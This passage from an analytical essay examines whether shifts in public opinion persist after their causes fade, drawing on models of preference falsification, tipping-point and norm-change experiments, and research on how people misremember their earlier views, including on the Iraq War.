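If troublemakers ask ten questions a month and everyone else asks ten, the chance that a given question came from a troublemaker is one half. If everyone else asks ninety, it is one in ten. Onlookers withdraw their cooperation from people they suspect, so questioners lose less cooperation where questioning is common. A group can therefore settle into either frequent or rare questioning. When the penalty doesn't depend on how many people question, Galindo-Silva finds only one equilibrium, as Kuran's equations imply for a fixed fine.

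The habit of judging for oneself builds up and runs down slowly. In each period only a fraction δ of members reconsider whether to keep it up, or leave and make room for newcomers, so that

Jₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)Jₜ + δH

where H is the share of those reconsidering who decide that the habit is worth having. That decision depends on how much questioning they expect in later periods. If someone removes all the penalties for dissent, people who had an independent view and were hiding it can speak at once. People who never formed one have nothing to reveal, and the group can replace them only as fast as its membership turns over.

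In Galindo-Silva's worked example, 5% of members are replaced each period. If fewer than about 12% of members have kept up the habit of questioning, the group cannot return to a questioning culture unaided, whatever its members expect. If more than about 19% have, it always recovers. Between those levels, recovery depends on whether members expect it. In the trap, where questioning has collapsed, only about 2% keep up the habit. Even if every newcomer took it up, the share could reach only 16% after three periods and 20% after four, so outside support has to last three periods to make recovery possible and four to guarantee it.

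This kind of persistence does not require anyone to keep punishing dissent. It is also hard to detect, because a person who goes along with the group may have no view, may be afraid to voice one, or may have one and not care to act on it. Galindo-Silva shows that observers cannot tell these cases apart from behaviour alone. The conformist group even performs better while nothing unusual happens, because it wastes no time on questions. In his model, the first dissent after a long silence may do more harm than good, since people who are out of practice are often wrong.

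His paper is theoretical, and he chose the numbers for illustration. As evidence, he cites a finding by Lichter and colleagues that East Germans from areas with denser secret-police surveillance were less active in civic life even decades after reunification. This finding fits the model, though it could also reflect lasting distrust among people with firm opinions.

The trap also depends on questioning being visible. If people could keep questioning in private without penalty, the bad equilibrium would disappear and about 84% of members would maintain their judgment. Galindo-Silva replies that testing a practice usually means asking other people to justify it, because they hold information the questioner lacks. This is more convincing for an investment committee than for a public question that anyone can read about alone. Where critics can publish and people can read them in private, private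 doubts should survive much longer than in his example.

### Models that track both opinions

*Impact of Cognitive Dissonance on Social Hysteresis* (Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron, 2024) studies the persistence of opinion shifts with a simpler model, in which private and expressed opinions can both change. Each person privately holds one of two opinions and expresses one of the two, which may differ from the private one. At each step, the computer randomly picks one person and a group of q others whose expressed opinions that person can hear.

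The person first decides what to say. With probability p they act independently and say what they think. Otherwise the group influences them. Someone who has been saying what they think changes what they say only if all q others say the opposite. Someone who has been pretending will speak honestly if even one of the others voices the opinion they privately hold.

The person then reconsiders what they think. With probability p they do so independently, which the model treats as a coin toss between changing their mind and keeping it. Otherwise they adopt the group's opinion, but only if the group is unanimous and they are already expressing that opinion themselves. The order of these two steps makes no difference to where opinion settles.

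When p is low, one opinion ends up with a majority, and when p is high, the population splits evenly. With groups of one or two, the outcome switches at a single value of p. With groups of three or more, both outcomes are stable over a range of p, so a population keeps the consensus or division it started with. For groups of three, this range is between about 0.21 and 0.25 according to the equations. At p = 0.23, about 92% of people voice an established majority opinion and about 81% privately hold it, but the same population could also be evenly split in both voiced and private opinion.

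If people gradually became more independent-minded, an existing consensus would hold until p reached about 0.25 and then break up. It would not form again until p had dropped below 0.21. This is hysteresis, but only over a narrow range of conditions, and a modest further rise in independence is enough to break the consensus.

The hysteresis in small groups comes from the rule that people change their minds only toward what they are already saying. An earlier version of the model by Jędrzejewski and colleagues (2018) let people privately adopt the group's view while still arguing against it aloud, and hysteresis appeared only with groups of five or more. Kamińska and Sznajd-Weron conclude that people could make society more responsive by not talking themselves into the opinions they have voiced. In their results, a consensus also forms under more conditions without the rule. That can be a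 benefit, but it may be unwelcome if the consensus is mistaken.

Both versions have people revise their private and expressed opinions equally often. Kamińska, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Competition between private and expressed opinions in binary choice*, relaxed this assumption by letting each step change only one of the two, the private opinion with probability α and the expressed opinion otherwise. Changing α affected how many people ended up holding or voicing each opinion in the newer version of the model, but not in the older one. When everyone could meet everyone else and groups had three members, hysteresis disappeared once α passed a value between 0.8 and 0.9, meaning that people reconsidered their private opinion at least four times as often as what they said. With groups of four or more, hysteresis narrowed but remained.

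The pattern changed when people had few contacts. In networks where each person knew about five others, groups of four or five produced hysteresis only when people mostly revised what they thought rather than what they said, and it grew as they revised their thoughts more often. With 15 or 50 contacts each, the results again resembled those for a fully connected population. Frequent private reflection can therefore weaken hysteresis in a well-connected profession but strengthen it among people who talk to only a few others.

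Nobody knows the right values of q and α for any actual public debate. These models make it more plausible that opinion can depend on its history, because they produce this effect without Kuran's rewards and penalties. They also show that a small change in who talks to whom or how often people reconsider can remove this dependence, so a claim of hysteresis in a particular case needs its own evidence.

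### Would private uncertainty remove the second equilibrium?

Hysteresis requires at least two stable levels of opinion under the same conditions. The theory of global games, in which each person has slightly different information, casts doubt on whether two such levels exist. In *Regime Change and Revolutionary Entrepreneurs*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) calls the theory an important challenge to a family of models that includes Kuran's, and credits the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin with applying it to the fall of regimes.

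In a simplified example, the payoff from joining the new side is θ + S − 1, where θ is the strength of its case and S is the share of people who join. The payoff from staying out is 0. If everyone knows that θ is 0.6, everyone joining and no one joining are both equilibria, because the payoff from joining is 0.6 when all the others join and −0.4 when none do.

Now suppose each person has only a private estimate of θ that is accurate but not perfect. Anyone whose estimate is well above 1 will join no matter what others do, and anyone whose estimate is well below 0 will stay out. Someone with an estimate just under 1 knows that many others probably have estimates over 1, so they join too. That makes people with slightly lower estimates willing to join, and so on down. The same reasoning applies upward from those who are sure to stay out, and the two lines of reasoning meet at a single cutoff.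 A person exactly at the cutoff has no idea whether their estimate is high or low compared with other people's, so they expect about half to join. Joining is worthwhile for them if θ + 0.5 − 1 is at least 0, which puts the cutoff at 0.5.

When θ is 0.6, almost everyone joins, and if it falls back to 0.4, almost everyone leaves. Opinion shifts at the same value of θ in both directions, so there is no hysteresis.

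Bueno de Mesquita's own model suggests one reply. A person in it who joins a failed revolt pays a cost k and gets nothing, however much they hate the regime. Someone with antigovernment feeling θᵢ joins only if

Pr(success) × γθᵢ ≥ k

where γ is the part of the benefit that goes only to participants. If nobody else will join, the chance of success is zero and the condition fails for everyone. No one is certain to join regardless of the others, so the chain of reasoning that starts from such people never begins. Silence is always an equilibrium, and under some conditions there is also one with a large revolt, even though everyone is privately uncertain. Bueno de Mesquita supposes that a society's culture and history decide between them. That makes room for hysteresis, but he assumes the role of history and does not derive it.

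The reply applies best to the silent societies Kuran describes, where even the most convinced person will not speak first. It applies less well to questions on which a few people speak up whatever the consequences, as Yudkowsky did about AI. It also gives less reason to expect a new consensus to last when some people openly oppose it. If 80% publicly support one side and 20% the other, both sides probably have members who would not move whatever others did, and the global-games argument can start from either group of committed members.

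A better defence is that people also share information, such as polls, headlines and memories of earlier debate. Morris and Shin's result requires sufficiently informative private signals. If the shared information is precise compared with people's private impressions, people no longer think they are equally likely to be anywhere in the crowd, and the second equilibrium can return. The objection should therefore be strongest on questions that people seldom discuss in public. It also largely doesn't apply to the loss of private judgment. In Galindo-Silva's model, a group far below the lower cutoff stays in the trap whatever its members expect, so changing how they form expectations cannot get it out.

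### Would random shocks erase history?

The economist Peyton Young and others have studied populations in which people sometimes act at random or make mistakes. Eventually, enough people will err at once to push the population past the tipping point. Over a very long time, it will cross back and forth many times, and the share of time it spends in each state will not depend on where it started. If all mistakes are equally likely, it will spend most of that time in the state that takes more mistakes to leave.

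With Kuran's numbers, while supporters of the new position are well rewarded, a push of 0.2 is enough to leave the old state and leaving the new one takes 0.8, so the new position is more likely in the long run. Once the extra rewards have gone, leaving the old state takes 0.5 and leaving the new one only 0.3. The old position is then more likely in the long run, even though public opinion can still stand at 80% for the new one.

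The length of the long run depends on the size of the group. Suppose a push of 0.3 is needed and each person independently has a 5% chance of deviating in any round. In a committee of ten, three or more people will deviate in the same round about once every 87 rounds. In a population of 1,000, the chance that 300 or more will deviate in a given round is less than one in 10¹⁴⁰. Independent deviations might therefore erase the effect of a committee's history within a few years, but would practically never do so in a country.

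But real shocks are seldom independent. A war, a recession or a scandal reaches millions of people in the same week and can change what many of them say at once. In a large population, how long a consensus lasts therefore depends mainly on how often an event is big enough to move expectations past the tipping point. A consensus that can absorb a push of 0.8 would survive nearly all shocks, but the next shock might overturn one that can absorb only 0.3.

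## Experiments on whether norms tip and stay tipped

In Kuran's model, people change what they say in public when they revise their estimate of how many others agree, even if their own opinion stays the same. Economists have tested this in field experiments on immigration in Pennsylvania and women's employment in Saudi Arabia. It is harder to show that a whole group has a tipping point, and harder still to show that the group keeps a new norm after the reason for adopting it has gone. Most of the evidence on those two points comes from laboratory games.

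### Changing what people say but not what they think

In the 2016 US presidential election, Donald Trump won the Pittsburgh metropolitan area while Hillary Clinton won the county at its centre. Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020), in *From Extreme to Mainstream*, used this split in a 2018 experiment with 1,600 people from the area. They told some participants only that Trump had won the metropolitan area and the others only that Clinton had won the county. They then offered everyone a dollar for authorising a donation to a group that campaigns for much less immigration. They promised half the participants anonymity and gave the other half reason to think that people from their area would see their decision on a website, perhaps with their name.

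| | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Told that Clinton won | 30% | 20% |
| Told that Trump won | 31% | 33% |

Private donations were almost the same in both groups, so the election news does not seem to have changed what people thought about immigration. It did change their estimates of how many others held anti-immigrant views. On average, participants who heard that Clinton had won guessed that 43% of Pittsburgh voters would agree with an anti-immigrant statement, and those who heard that Trump had won guessed 50%. The researchers asked for these guesses after the donation, so some donors may have inflated them to justify donating.

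The experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues is good evidence that people's expectations about others affect what they say, but much weaker evidence that public opinion in Pittsburgh has two stable levels. They estimate that each extra percentage point in the perceived popularity of anti-immigrant views raised public donations by 2.3 points. In Kuran's model, opinion can have two stable levels only if one more expected supporter brings in more than one actual supporter, so 2.3 looks large enough. But the margin of error extends from about 0.7 to 3.9, so the true effect could be below that threshold. The estimate is also based on beliefs about what voters think, whereas the model is about beliefs about what they will do in public.

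The 2018 experiment can't show whether the news about Trump removed a stigma or the news about Clinton created one. The same researchers' earlier online experiment, run in the weeks around the 2016 vote, supports the first explanation. Before the election, people donated less often when they expected a surveyor to see their choice. This gap disappeared after Trump won, and also among people who learned before the vote that Trump was becoming more popular.

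To study how people judge such statements, the researchers also asked 1,830 Democrats to divide $2 between themselves and a stranger who had made the donation. The Democrats gave noticeably more to strangers who had donated publicly in an area that Trump had won, and gave all the other donors about the same smaller amount. The researchers think this is because a public donor in a pro-Trump area might only be trying to please the neighbours. This supports Kuran's assumption that the penalty for a position shrinks as more people support it. It also means public support for a view becomes weaker evidence of private support as the view becomes popular. In Pittsburgh, though, the extra public donors were probably sincere, since people who heard that Trump had won were not significantly more likely to donate in public than in private.

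In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) told people in Saudi Arabia directly what their neighbours thought. They brought together 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 from the same part of the city. The average participant knew half of the others in the room. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many of the others had agreed.

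The researchers then told half the men the true number. Each man could take a gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app, and 23% of the uninformed men chose the app. The share was nine percentage points higher among the informed men, and the whole increase came from men who had underestimated the others' support. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the uninformed men. The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives had jobs.

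People may give the socially acceptable answer even when they are anonymous, so the researchers tested for this in a national survey of about 1,500 men. They gave half of the men a list of statements and asked only how many they agreed with. The average count was higher when the list included the statement about women working, and the size of the difference implied that 80% agreed with it. When asked directly, 82% agreed, so the men were probably not hiding their views in the survey.

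The men may not have been hiding their opinions from one another either. In another survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and those who rarely discussed it misjudged other men's opinions the most. Such misjudgment, called pluralistic ignorance, can arise from silence even if nobody falsifies a preference. The researchers also did not ask the men for their own opinions again after informing them, so they cannot rule out that the information persuaded some of the men. The Pittsburgh experiment separates what people say from what they believe more cleanly.

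*Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, an undated survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women working. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family, so people who misjudge opinion on one question may not misjudge opinion on a closely related question in the same way.

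The Saudi study is some evidence that a shift can last, because months later the informed men still believed that more of their neighbours supported women working. But the information was true and nobody withdrew it, so they had no reason to go back to their old estimate.

### How large a push it takes

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for the tipping point in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired group members at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face. Each partner typed a name for the face, and the pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who used a different name and never switched.

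In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less, only 6% of the other participants were using the new name by the end, and people who tried it generally went back to the old one. In the other five groups, where confederates made up between 25% and 31%, most of the other participants adopted the new name, and in some groups all of them did. In one pair of matched groups, the new name took over only in the group that had one more confederate.

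The researchers explain the result with a simple model in which people choose whichever name would have earned them the most in their last dozen or so interactions. In this model, the tipping point for a large population is 24.3%. It is higher if people remember more interactions, because they need to meet the new name more often before it looks like the better choice. Centola and colleagues warn that 25% is not a universal value.

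This is the most direct experimental evidence of a tipping point, but the participants had no private preference for one name over another and so had nothing to falsify. The confederates also stayed until the end, so the researchers did not test whether the new name would survive without them. It probably would have in the groups where everyone had adopted it, since anyone who went back to the old name alone would have lost money.

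### Groups stuck in a norm they would rather leave

Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) ran an experiment on whether bad norms survive because people misjudge what others want. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) removed this possible cause by telling participants how preferences were changing, and tested whether a bad norm would survive anyway.

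The experiment divided 1,020 students into 54 small societies, most with 20 members. In each round, every student met a randomly chosen partner and picked blue or green. At first blue paid everyone more, so every society settled on blue. The payoffs then changed for one randomly chosen student at a time, until nearly all of them could earn more from green. Two partners who picked different colours both paid a penalty, which was larger for whoever had picked the less popular colour, so the first people to switch lost the most.

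In the researchers' model, person *i* switches to green once the share of others who have switched reaches

fᵢ = 0.5 − 0.5(1 + γᵢ) × b/p

Here b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers, p is the largest possible penalty, and γᵢ is how many rounds sooner the person thinks the change would come if they switched. Kuran assumed that people ignore their own influence, which amounts to setting γᵢ to zero. The tipping point is the share at which even such people would switch, and the researchers varied it by changing b and p. They also tried several other interventions with the tipping point fixed at 43%.

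| Condition | Tipping point | Societies that changed to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Faster news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for leading the change | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Information on what similar societies preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
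| A poll on the preferred colour | 43% | 5 of 6 |

*Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later VoxEU column by the same researchers, reports ten changed societies in the last two rows, while the working paper reports nine.

In the baseline societies, no more than 20% of students ever chose green at the same time, although nearly everyone eventually preferred it. According to the formula, a person in the baseline, where the tipping point is 43% and b/p is about one-seventh, will switch first only if they think it will bring the change forward by about six rounds. In the easier condition, where the tipping point is 30%, one and a half rounds is enough. With the distribution of γᵢ fitted to the experimental data, about 1% of people would go first in the baseline and about 55% in the easier condition. A baseline society of 20 would therefore usually have nobody willing to start,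 which is also the problem in Kuran's silent societies.

The poll is the best evidence for multiple equilibria. Payoffs were the same in the poll societies as in the baseline, yet five of the six poll societies changed and none of the baseline societies did. The students already knew roughly how many of them preferred green, so the poll can't have worked mainly by correcting their beliefs about that. It probably worked by giving everyone a moment when they could expect the others to switch, much as a fire alarm does in Yudkowsky's essay. Faster news of other people's choices had no such effect. Would-be leaders quickly saw that nearly everyone was still choosing blue, which discouraged them from trying to start a change.

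The researchers report that their model correctly predicted the outcomes in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows of the table. It would not have predicted the effect of the poll, because it normally implies no change when the tipping point is 43%. They explain that effect by inferring, from what the students did afterwards, that the poll more than quadrupled γᵢ. The model works well when expectations are stable but can't predict how much an event will change them, which is close to Kuran's view of why revolutions surprise people.

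When students could set the penalty themselves, they raised it over time. Even those who wanted change raised it, apparently to avoid the costs of a long transition. Students who had just lost a lot of money were especially likely to do so. In this experiment, the people who suffered from social pressure also strengthened it, whereas Kuran treats such pressure as something people face.

In these societies, a norm outlasted the preferences that produced it. Andreoni and colleagues changed preferences in only one direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the move to green would have survived a return to the old preferences.

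### Raising an incentive and lowering it again

A full test of hysteresis has to change an incentive, change it back, and compare what people do before the first change and after the second. Two laboratory studies of group effort do this.

In *A Change Would Do You Good*, Brandts and Cooper (2004) put people into "firms" of four employees whose output depended on whoever worked least. Everyone was paid a bonus based on that output. With a low bonus, most firms fell to the lowest possible effort, since one person's hard work is wasted if a colleague doesn't match it. Raising the bonus got many firms to work harder together, and when the researchers later cut it, effort hardly fell. Large increases worked no better than small ones, and simply restarting the game did not help. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the increase mattered mainly as a signal for everyone to try harder at once.

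*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Romero, 2011) tested whether groups facing the same cost of effort behave differently depending on whether that cost has been rising or falling. The 128 students played in 32 fixed groups of four for 60 rounds, each choosing high or low effort. At a cost of 0.5, a student who chose low effort earned $0.75 whatever the others did. A student who chose high effort earned $3 if the other three did too, and lost $1.50 otherwise. "Everyone high" and "everyone low" were therefore both equilibria. For half the groups, the cost started near zero, rose until high effort was never worthwhile, and came back down. For the other half, it started high, fell, and rose again. Each group played three rounds at 0.5 on the way up and three on the way down. The table shows how often all four members chose high effort.

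| Order of costs | First time at 0.5 | Second time at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | 85% | 56% |
| High, low, high | 13% | 69% |

Groups with identical payoffs coordinated on high effort 85% of the time if they had started from a low cost and 13% of the time if they had started from a high one. A temporary cut in the cost then raised the lower rate to 69%. The gain remained after the cost returned to its earlier level, which is the hysteresis that the theory describes.

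The students' choices also depended on more of their past than the simple theory allows. In both the 56% and the 13% cases, the cost had just fallen from a level at which high effort never paid. If people looked only at the most recent state, as they do in Kuran's model, the two figures should be about the same. The groups at 56% had cooperated successfully earlier in the session, and many of them did so again. Some students also kept choosing high effort long after it had stopped making sense. At a cost of 0.99, two-thirds of those who had started from a low cost still chose it, risking a loss of $4.44 to gain about four cents.

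In a randomised experiment, the economist Omar Al-Ubaydli found that precedent makes a bad equilibrium harder to leave, but less so than earlier studies had suggested. Those studies let precedents arise naturally. Cautious groups are more likely both to fall into the safe, inefficient outcome and to stay there, so their caution can look like the effect of precedent. Romero's comparisons are less exposed to this problem because he chose the order of costs himself.

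Both effort games make it unusually easy for a good outcome to last. Everyone earns more when everyone works hard, so once a group is working hard, nobody wants to stop. A shift in public opinion usually has losers who would like to reverse it, so the persistence in these games is probably close to a best case.

In a field experiment, day-care centres introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, then removed it. According to 1Cademy's *Lasting Negative Effect of Fines on Social Norms*, a short textbook summary, parents came late more often under the fine and continued to do so after it ended. The summary attributes this to parents having learned that lateness was acceptable. If so, their own attitudes had changed, and the new behaviour could have lasted even if each parent had ignored what the others did.

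### What assigned payoffs leave out

An experimenter who pays people to prefer green knows exactly what they prefer and when that changed. Historians and pollsters almost never know this about real opinions. This knowledge is the main reason to trust the experimental finding that norms outlast the preferences behind them. The games also show that money, a penalty for standing out and some memory of earlier rounds can be enough to produce both tipping points and hysteresis, without fear of the authorities or loyalty to a cause.

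Choosing blue in these games doesn't require anyone to betray a conviction. The utility of integrity, as Kuran calls it, amounts to only a few cents or dollars, so the games may overstate how easily people abandon a sincere opinion in public. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to an established behaviour makes it harder to change. When they added a bias toward the old convention to their simulations, the minority needed to overturn it grew only slightly, but a fixed bias represents conviction only crudely.

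A shift in expressed concern could also last longer than shifts in laboratory experiments if people sincerely hold the concern. An experimenter can instantly change which colour is rewarded, but people who have come to believe that something is dangerous will not stop believing it just because social pressure eases. Games with assigned payoffs can't capture this, because the participants have nothing to persuade one another of.

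The penalties are also unusually hard to avoid. A student who meets a partner has to pick a colour, and a mismatch costs money at once. Someone at a dinner party who hears a strong view about immigration or AI can change the subject or say they aren't sure. Romero's sessions lasted about 45 minutes with the same four people throughout, so they provide little evidence on whether a new norm would survive for years as many of the people are replaced.

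The experiments also don't resolve the objection from global games, because Romero's students all saw the same payoffs, and Andreoni and colleagues told their students how preferences would change. People arguing about a distant risk share much less information.

The Pittsburgh design could test hysteresis with opinions that people already hold. Researchers could tell participants that Trump had won their area, then later give the same people news that he had lost there and offer them the donation again. If public donations fell back from 33% to about 20%, people would be following the latest news. If donations stayed near 33% while participants' estimates of their neighbours' views fell, the earlier shift would have outlasted its cause.

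## How people remember their own earlier opinions

Historians and pollsters often have to rely on what people say about their past opinions. Kuran argues that these accounts become unreliable once opinion has shifted.

### Why people turn the clock back

Kuran writes that after a revolution many people will prudently "turn the clock back", claiming that they stopped believing in the old government, and first took a risk by opposing it, earlier than they really did. Someone who served the old government until its last month can say he had despised it for years and stayed only out of fear.

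He may be telling the truth, since Kuran thinks many people under such governments do hide their views. Four years before the Iranian revolution, for example, most politically important Iranians rushed to join a party the Shah had founded. Kuran's evidence that many of them privately resented joining comes from accounts they gave after the Shah had fallen, when, as he admits in a note, they had a strong incentive to say so. A diary or a secret ballot from before the revolution would be better evidence.

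A historian who believes all the later accounts will overestimate how much hidden opposition there was and how likely the revolution was. Kuran thinks historians would make this mistake even without misleading witnesses, because they rely on mental shortcuts. With the availability heuristic, people judge by whatever information comes to mind most easily, and after a revolution the facts that pointed toward it stand out. Kuran says Marxist historians noticed the many strikes in the decades before 1917 but tended to overlook that strikes were far rarer in the last of those decades than in the one before, and that the war had produced a wave of support for the Tsar. With the representativeness heuristic, people expect a cause to resemble its effect. A great upheaval seems to need a great cause, so historians look to economic trends and overlook a ruler's misjudgment or a run of coincidences.

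Kuran admires Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century historian of the French Revolution, for guarding against such errors. Tocqueville reported that French people of all backgrounds later tried to conceal what they had thought before the revolution, and he worked almost entirely from documents written before it. This protected him from unreliable witnesses, but he still concluded that the revolution was inevitable and that chance had played no part.

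After an event, it is reasonable to revise somewhat one's view of how likely it was, because the event is itself evidence. Suppose a historian gives equal weight to two views of a regime, one giving it a 10% chance of falling within the decade and the other a 50% chance, so that her overall estimate is 30%. If the regime then falls, the second view becomes five times as likely as the first, and she should now think that the chance had been about 43%. Revising further would be a mistake. In practice, nobody can say exactly how large the reasonable revision is, so it is hard to show that a particular historian has revised too much. It is much easier to show that people misremember their own forecasts, because their memories can be checked against what they wrote down at the time.

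### Lying and misremembering

Kuran's argument from prudence is about people who knowingly misreport their past, but psychologists have mostly studied people who honestly misremember it. A liar still knows that he supported the old position, and may remember how many of his friends did too, so he can use that knowledge to judge how firm the new consensus is. Someone who has honestly misremembered no longer has that knowledge to use.

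People who lie about their earlier opinions are likely to do so more when others are listening and less when someone can check, and to claim they held whatever view is now respectable. People who have forgotten an earlier opinion and honestly guess at it are likely to make errors even in anonymous surveys and on questions nobody cares about. Their guesses are likely to lean toward the view they now hold, whether or not it is popular.

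HuffPost's *Americans Say 2-to-1 That We Never Should Have Invaded Iraq* says that many people who once supported the war either misremember their position or are unwilling to admit it. A single poll can rarely distinguish the two. But in this poll, only just over a third of Americans said they remembered very clearly what led the country to send troops. People with hazy memories of the debate could easily be wrong about the position they held at the time.

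### Experiments on forecasts

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began the experimental study of hindsight bias in 1975. He gave readers a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and told some of them how it had ended. Those readers judged that ending more likely than the other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

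That experiment compared different people. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested whether people misremember their own forecasts. According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, 119 people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to Peking and Moscow in 1972. After the trips, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. People generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. They also generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, but this error was smaller. Bernstein and colleagues (2016) give the example of participants who thought Nixon was unlikely to meet Chairman Mao but later recalled thinking it likely.

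Participants might have wanted to look well informed about Nixon's diplomacy, but a social motive is harder to see in another Fischhoff study, from 1977, described by Blank and colleagues. After learning, for example, that the story of Aladdin comes from Persia and not China, participants remembered having been more confident of the right answer than they had been. People seem to mix what they have just learned with what they knew before, even when they gain almost nothing by it.

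The Center for the Study of Intelligence says that the results match the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised by events. That remark covers both analysts who honestly misremember what they expected and those who hide their surprise to protect their reputations. In a profession that values foresight, the two tendencies probably reinforce each other.

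### Experiments on opinions

Opinions on public questions, unlike forecasts, often have no right or wrong answer, but people can misremember them too. In 1973, George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high school students what they thought of bussing children between districts to integrate schools. The students later discussed the question in small groups with others who shared their view and one person working for the researchers, who argued hard for the other side. Students tended to move toward that person's position. When they tried to recall their original opinions, their answers were closer to their new opinions than to what they had first written. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found a similar bias in 1970 among students who changed their minds after writing an essay against their own position.

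*Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change* (Wolfe and Williams, 2018) tested the same effect on a belief about facts, so it is more relevant to concern about a danger. At the start of term, students rated on a nine-point scale how far they believed that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Between seven and eleven weeks later, 128 students who had answered near either end of the scale read a text of about 1,900 words that used research to argue one side. They then rated their belief again, handed in the sheet, and tried to circle the number they had chosen at the start of term. A second experiment repeated this with small changes and another 117 students.

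In the table, 1 is the most extreme form of a student's original view and 9 is the most extreme form of the opposite view.

| | Start of term | After reading | Recalled start of term |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, text agreed with student | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| First experiment, text disagreed | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Second experiment, text agreed with student | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |
| Second experiment, text disagreed | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |

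A simple formula describes the pattern:

recalled view = past view + w × (present view − past view)

A w of 0 means people remember their earlier opinion perfectly, and a w of 1 means they think they have always held their present view. In both experiments, w was about 0.75 for the students who read an opposing text. Their beliefs moved by about 1.8 points, but they remembered a change of less than half a point.

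This calculation slightly overstates the error. The researchers had selected students who gave extreme answers, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nothing has changed their minds. The students who read a text they agreed with also drifted toward the middle, by about 0.4 points, which is roughly the size of this effect. Subtracting their figures from those of the other group lowers w to between 0.6 and 0.7.

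The students had little reason to lie, since they knew the researchers had their original answers. Careless reading doesn't explain the errors either, because students who remembered the text better were no better at recalling their earlier beliefs. But Wolfe and Williams chose spanking as the topic partly because most undergraduates have no children and hold no firm opinion about it. People who have argued for a position in public, or lost friends over it, would probably remember it better.

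### Panels that follow the same people

Some surveys have recorded people's opinions and, years later, asked the same people to recall them. *Can Voters Predict Changes in Their Own Attitudes?* (Lowenthal and Loewenstein, 2001) describes several. In one, Gregory Markus used a panel study that began in 1965 with 1,669 American high school seniors and their parents. Panel members gave their positions on issues such as welfare spending and equality for women in 1973. In 1982 they gave their current positions and tried to recall their earlier ones. Their views had been fairly stable, but they remembered them as more stable than they were.

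Richard Niemi and colleagues studied a national panel in which 78% of Americans named the same party affiliation in 1972 and 1976. Of these, 96% correctly said they had not changed. The other 22% had changed, yet 91% of them also said they had not. About 77% of the panel therefore remembered correctly, but nearly all of them were people who had not changed. So recall can look quite accurate in a survey and still be useless for studying the people who changed.

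During the 1996 presidential campaign, Lowenthal and Loewenstein asked 163 Pennsylvania voters to rate two issues and two candidates from 0 to 100, once in August and again in October. In October, the voters also said whether their ratings had changed.

| Topic | Rating moved by 10 points or more | Said their rating had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare reform | 55% | 18% |
| Importance of the environment | 47% | 13% |
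| Bill Clinton | 53% | 25% |
| Bob Dole | 47% | 27% |

The researchers found no statistically significant sign that people who had changed were more likely to report a change than people who hadn't. They concede that some of the movement may be noise, since a voter who says 60 one month and 70 the next may feel the same both times. If so, some voters were right to say they had not changed. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the 28% of responses, across all topics, that moved by 20 points or more. Still, few voters crossed from one half of the scale to the other, so the panel is better evidence that people forget changes in degree than that they forget changing sides.

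In 1989, the psychologist Michael Ross proposed that these results occur because people seldom retrieve an old opinion from memory. They start with what they think now and adjust it according to their theory of how opinions change. Most people assume that political opinions stay much the same, so they make little or no adjustment and can misremember their earlier views without any social pressure.

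Ross's account also implies that people will exaggerate a change if they expect to have changed. Many people believe that everyone's politics grow more conservative with age. In Markus's panel, the parents thought their politics had changed more than their children thought their own had, although the two generations did not differ significantly in how much they had actually changed.

### Votes for winners and support for the Iraq War

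Kuran notes that after an election more people claim to have voted for the winner than actually did. He takes this as an everyday example of people misrepresenting their earlier preferences. Nobody can check how an individual voted, so people can lie without being caught. But the same surplus could also arise because some people misremember their vote, or because supporters of a losing candidate are less willing to answer pollsters.

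The Iraq War gives a clearer view of a large shift, because pollsters recorded opinion in 2003 and asked people in 2015 what they had thought at the time. According to YouGov's *Memories of Iraq* (2015), an average of 54% of Britons said the decision to go to war was right across the company's 21 polls between March and December 2003. In 2015, only 37% said they had thought so at the time.

The remembered figure of 37% lies between the share of Britons who supported the war in 2003 and the share who supported it later. YouGov's *Public opinion on Iraq* (2014) reports that 23% of Britons said the war had been right, and YouGov's *One in five Britons believe Tony Blair should be tried* reports the same figure from a poll two decades after the invasion. If support was also about 23% in 2015, the remembered figure was a little over halfway from the 2003 figure to the 2015 one, which gives a w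 of about 0.55.

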